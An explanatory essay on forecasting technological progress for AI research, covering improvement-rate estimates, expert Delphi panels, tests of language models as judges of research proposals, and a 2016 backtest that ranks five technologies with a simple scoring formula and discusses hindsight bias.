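A new technology often starts out worse than the one it might replace. The useful comparison is between the two at the date when people would use them, which requires a forecast of how fast each will improve. Performance in most technologies grows roughly exponentially over the long run, according to the evidence reviewed by Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. If the established technology is *h* times better today, the new one catches up after

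$$t=\frac{\ln h}{\ln(1+g_{\text{new}})-\ln(1+g_{\text{old}})}$$

years, where *g* is the yearly rate of improvement. With a lead of 8 times, an old technology improving by 20 per cent a year and a new one improving by 50 per cent, this takes 9.3 years. If the new one improves by only 35 per cent a year, it takes 17.7 years. The rates therefore need to be fairly accurate.

Few technologies have long enough records to measure their rate of improvement directly, so researchers have tried to predict it from patents. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) compared several patent measures for 30 technologies whose rates were known. They repeatedly held back some of the data and checked how well each measure predicted it. The centrality of a technology's patents worked best, accounting for 64 per cent of the variance in improvement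 rates. This is a good result for a measure so easy to calculate, but its typical error is still 60 per cent of the error from assuming that every technology improves at the average rate (the square root of the unexplained 0.36 is 0.6).

Singh and colleagues then applied the method to 1,757 technologies covering 97 per cent of American patents. The 30 technologies with known rates of improvement cover less than 15 per cent. The predicted rates run from 1.9 per cent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 per cent, for managing networks of client-server applications. Most of the fastest-improving technologies are software. People have rarely measured long-run performance in software, so the highest predictions are among the hardest to check.

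A technology isn't important just because it is improving quickly. It may be improving at something few people need, or a rival technology may be improving just as fast. An assessor still has to apply the counterfactual procedure and ask what people would use instead.

Forecasting the direction of research requires estimating how quickly each competing approach will get cheaper. Suppose that over the next three years, new chips will cut the cost of training Transformers to a quarter and the cost of training a rival design to half. Researchers using the rival will be able to do more than before, so work on it will probably speed up, but its cost relative to Transformers will have doubled. If researchers respond to relative cost, the field will move away from the rival.

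### Asking experts

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique for collecting expert forecasts. Experts answer questions separately, organisers summarise the answers and send them back, and the experts comment or revise. This lets them learn from one another's reasons with less pressure to agree with whoever is most senior.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a version of it to decide what AI forecasters should work on. They invited 32 experts, mostly in economics and forecasting, and 15 took part. The experts first answered four open questions, such as which methods researchers should prioritise. The organisers merged similar answers and returned them for discussion. Twelve experts then rated the resulting questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, though many skipped some items.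 These are some of the average ratings:

| Question or method | Importance | Feasibility | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 | 8 |
| Methods combining statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| How to identify the likely paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 | 9 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 | 9 |
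| Extrapolating trends | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| The Delphi technique | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |

Identifying the paths to transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change society, is much the same task as drawing a technology tree. The panel thought this was important but hard. Among the methods, combining statistics with judgement scored highest for importance, but only six people rated it. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen to 4.19, below the 4.29 for identifying clear forecasting targets. The ratings show that the panel wanted forecasters to test their methods, but they aren't good enough to rank methods with similar scores.

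Extrapolation has had at least one impressive success in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Forecasters can combine extrapolation with judgement by starting from the trend and asking experts only about what it leaves out, such as a chip shortage.

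When experts disagree, asking for conditional forecasts can show what evidence would change their minds. In a small survey soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (forecasters with excellent records on general questions) how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answers were 20 per cent for the specialists and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent, which suggests that this one result would remove most of the disagreement. AI systems beating people on a benchmark of day-long tasks would have changed little, because many in both groups already expected it.

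The same approach works for a single technology. Two engineers who disagree about a new chip may find that they would agree if they knew whether it could train a large model without breaking down, which may be easy to test.

### Asking language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models can judge ideas instead. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two competing research ideas and asked which had worked better on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for searching papers. A model trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs and given the same tool was right 77 per cent of the time.

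The trained model's accuracy falls to 63.6 per cent on ideas from unpublished projects, which are closer to what someone faces when choosing what to try next. On pairs of ideas in language processing, human experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, against 64.4 per cent for the model.

The best-known test of models' research judgement measures their agreement with experts, which may not be worth much if experts can't predict results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only an estimated 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for preferences they felt strongly about afterwards. The team then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by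 at least two points out of five, for which estimated agreement was 77 per cent.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't show which model is best. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had no web search.

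The test measures whether models share researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which one in each pair was better. We can reasonably conclude that models can't yet stand in for a panel of safety researchers, but not that the panel is right.

Models seem to be better at finding a broad direction than at turning it into a concrete plan. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models that had read the literature up to 2025, with papers published in 2026. As a group, the models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers, but they rarely proposed the concrete approaches that people went on to use. In a blinded review, experts rated the ideas that no human paper shared as the weakest, which suggests that the models' most original ideas were not opportunities that people had missed.

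Models tend to approve of whatever they are shown. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test using machine-learning proposals, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B correctly identified every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5 per cent of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the figure for unsound proposals to 56 per cent but lowered the figure for sound ones to 74 per cent. Asking a model to choose between two proposals avoids this problem, because it can't approve both.

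The other lesson is to give models the results of earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of experiments that had taken over 171,000 GPU-hours. When models had lessons from past experiments in the same setting, the rank correlation between their predictions and the actual results rose by 0.27. Providing these lessons could help more than switching to a different model. A laboratory that keeps records of its failed experiments will therefore be able to give a model useful information that isn't in published papers.

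### A backtest from the end of 2016

A backtest applies a forecasting method to a past date, using only what people knew then, and compares the forecast with what happened. Suppose an assessor at the end of 2016 wants to rank five technologies by how much they will contribute to AI research over the next ten years.

Graphics chips had been the standard hardware for neural networks for about four years. In 2015, "neural network" had become the most connected concept in Krenn and colleagues' data. The alternatives to graphics chips were ordinary processors and reprogrammable chips, which Microsoft was using in its data centres. ImageNet was the main benchmark in computer vision, and researchers often trained a network on it before adapting the network to other images. But the best systems' error rate on ImageNet was about 3 per cent, which left little further improvement to measure.

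Attention was part of Google's new translation system, and researchers had also tried it for describing images and recognising speech. Nearly all of these systems added it to a recurrent network. TensorFlow was a year old and very popular, though Theano, Torch and Caffe did similar work. Google had announced its TPU in May 2016 and said it was about ten times as energy-efficient as the alternatives. The chip could run finished models but not train them, and nobody outside Google could use it.

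A simple score is

$$S=B\times\log_2 G\times(1-R)$$

where *B* is breadth, the share of AI projects likely to use the technology, and *G* is the gain, the factor by which it makes their work cheaper. *R* is replaceability, the share of the gain (counted in doublings) that people would still get from the next-best alternative. The values below are invented for illustration, and the last column is a rough judgement of how the five turned out:

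| Technology | Breadth | Gain | Replaceability | Score | Forecast rank | Rank by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | 70% | 16× | 30% | 1.96 | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 30% | 8× | 50% | 0.45 | 2 | 4 |
| Attention | 25% | 2× | 40% | 0.15 | 3 | 2 |
| TensorFlow | 50% | 4× | 90% | 0.10 | 4 | 5 |
| TPU | 5% | 8× | 60% | 0.06 | 5 | 3 |

The forecast was right about graphics chips, which are still the most widely used hardware for training. It was also right to put TensorFlow low despite its popularity, since many researchers soon left it for PyTorch. ImageNet lost importance after its yearly competition ended in 2017 and much of the field turned to language. In June 2017 the Transformer made attention the main part of the network instead of an addition to it. A month earlier Google had announced its second TPU, which could train models, and the company now trains Gemini on later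 versions.

The assessor underrated both technologies by scoring them in their 2016 form. If the assessor had expected attention to reach half of all projects with a gain of 8×, attention would have scored 0.90 and come second. But for attention's average score to match ImageNet's, the assessor would have had to think this outcome at least 40 per cent likely, and few people would have gone that high in 2016. It would have been more realistic to give attention a range of 0.15 to 0.90 and treat it as a small investment that could have a large effect.

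The rank correlation between the forecast and the outcome is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 10}{5\times 24}=0.5$$

where *d* is the difference between a technology's two ranks and *n* is the number of technologies. Ranking by breadth alone gives 0.1, so allowing for gain and replaceability seems to help. However, five technologies are far too few to be sure. Putting them in random order would give a correlation of 0.5 or more about 22 per cent of the time.

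The single score also combines a technology's effect on the pace of research with its effect on the direction. By 2016 graphics chips had already moved the field towards neural networks, and over the next ten years they mostly let researchers do more of the same work. Attention did more to change which networks people built. To judge direction, an assessor would have to score each technology separately for recurrent, convolutional and attention-based networks. Graphics chips would then have scored higher for convolutional and attention-based networks, which can train in parallel, than for recurrent ones.

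### How hindsight enters

All five candidates in this backtest are technologies that people still remember, so hindsight affected it before any scoring began. A real list from 2016 would have included OpenAI's Universe, a platform for training AI systems on games and websites, which launched that December and soon fell out of use. It would also have included generative adversarial networks, which produce images by having two networks compete and which many researchers found more exciting than attention. A method that ranks these five fairly well might have ranked several failures above them.

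The values are also suspect, because it is easy to call TensorFlow 90 per cent replaceable when you know about PyTorch, which didn't launch publicly until January 2017. An assessor who said 60 per cent would have given TensorFlow a score of 0.40 and ranked it third. That change alone lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2.

An assessment can also mistakenly include evidence from after its date. Google's paper on the first TPU reported that it ran models 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and graphics chips of its generation, but the paper came out in 2017, too late for an assessment set in 2016. In their study of topic prediction, Krenn and colleagues drew their list of concepts from papers up to 2020, so it included terms that a forecaster several years earlier couldn't have known. Language models are even less suitable for assessing 2016 because their training data covers what happened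 afterward. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their model on papers published after its training data ended.

A better backtest would draw its candidates at random from the programmes of 2016 conferences, and the people scoring them would see only documents from before 2017. Different people would judge the outcomes without seeing the scores. The backtest would cover dozens of technologies and several starting years, and compare the results with those of a simple rule, such as ranking technologies by current use.

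Writing the forecast down first is the only complete protection against hindsight. An assessor could record estimates of the breadth, gain and replaceability of each of today's candidates, along with the evidence and a date for checking them. Some estimates, such as how many projects will use a new chip, could be checked within a year or two, long before anyone knows how much the chip mattered.
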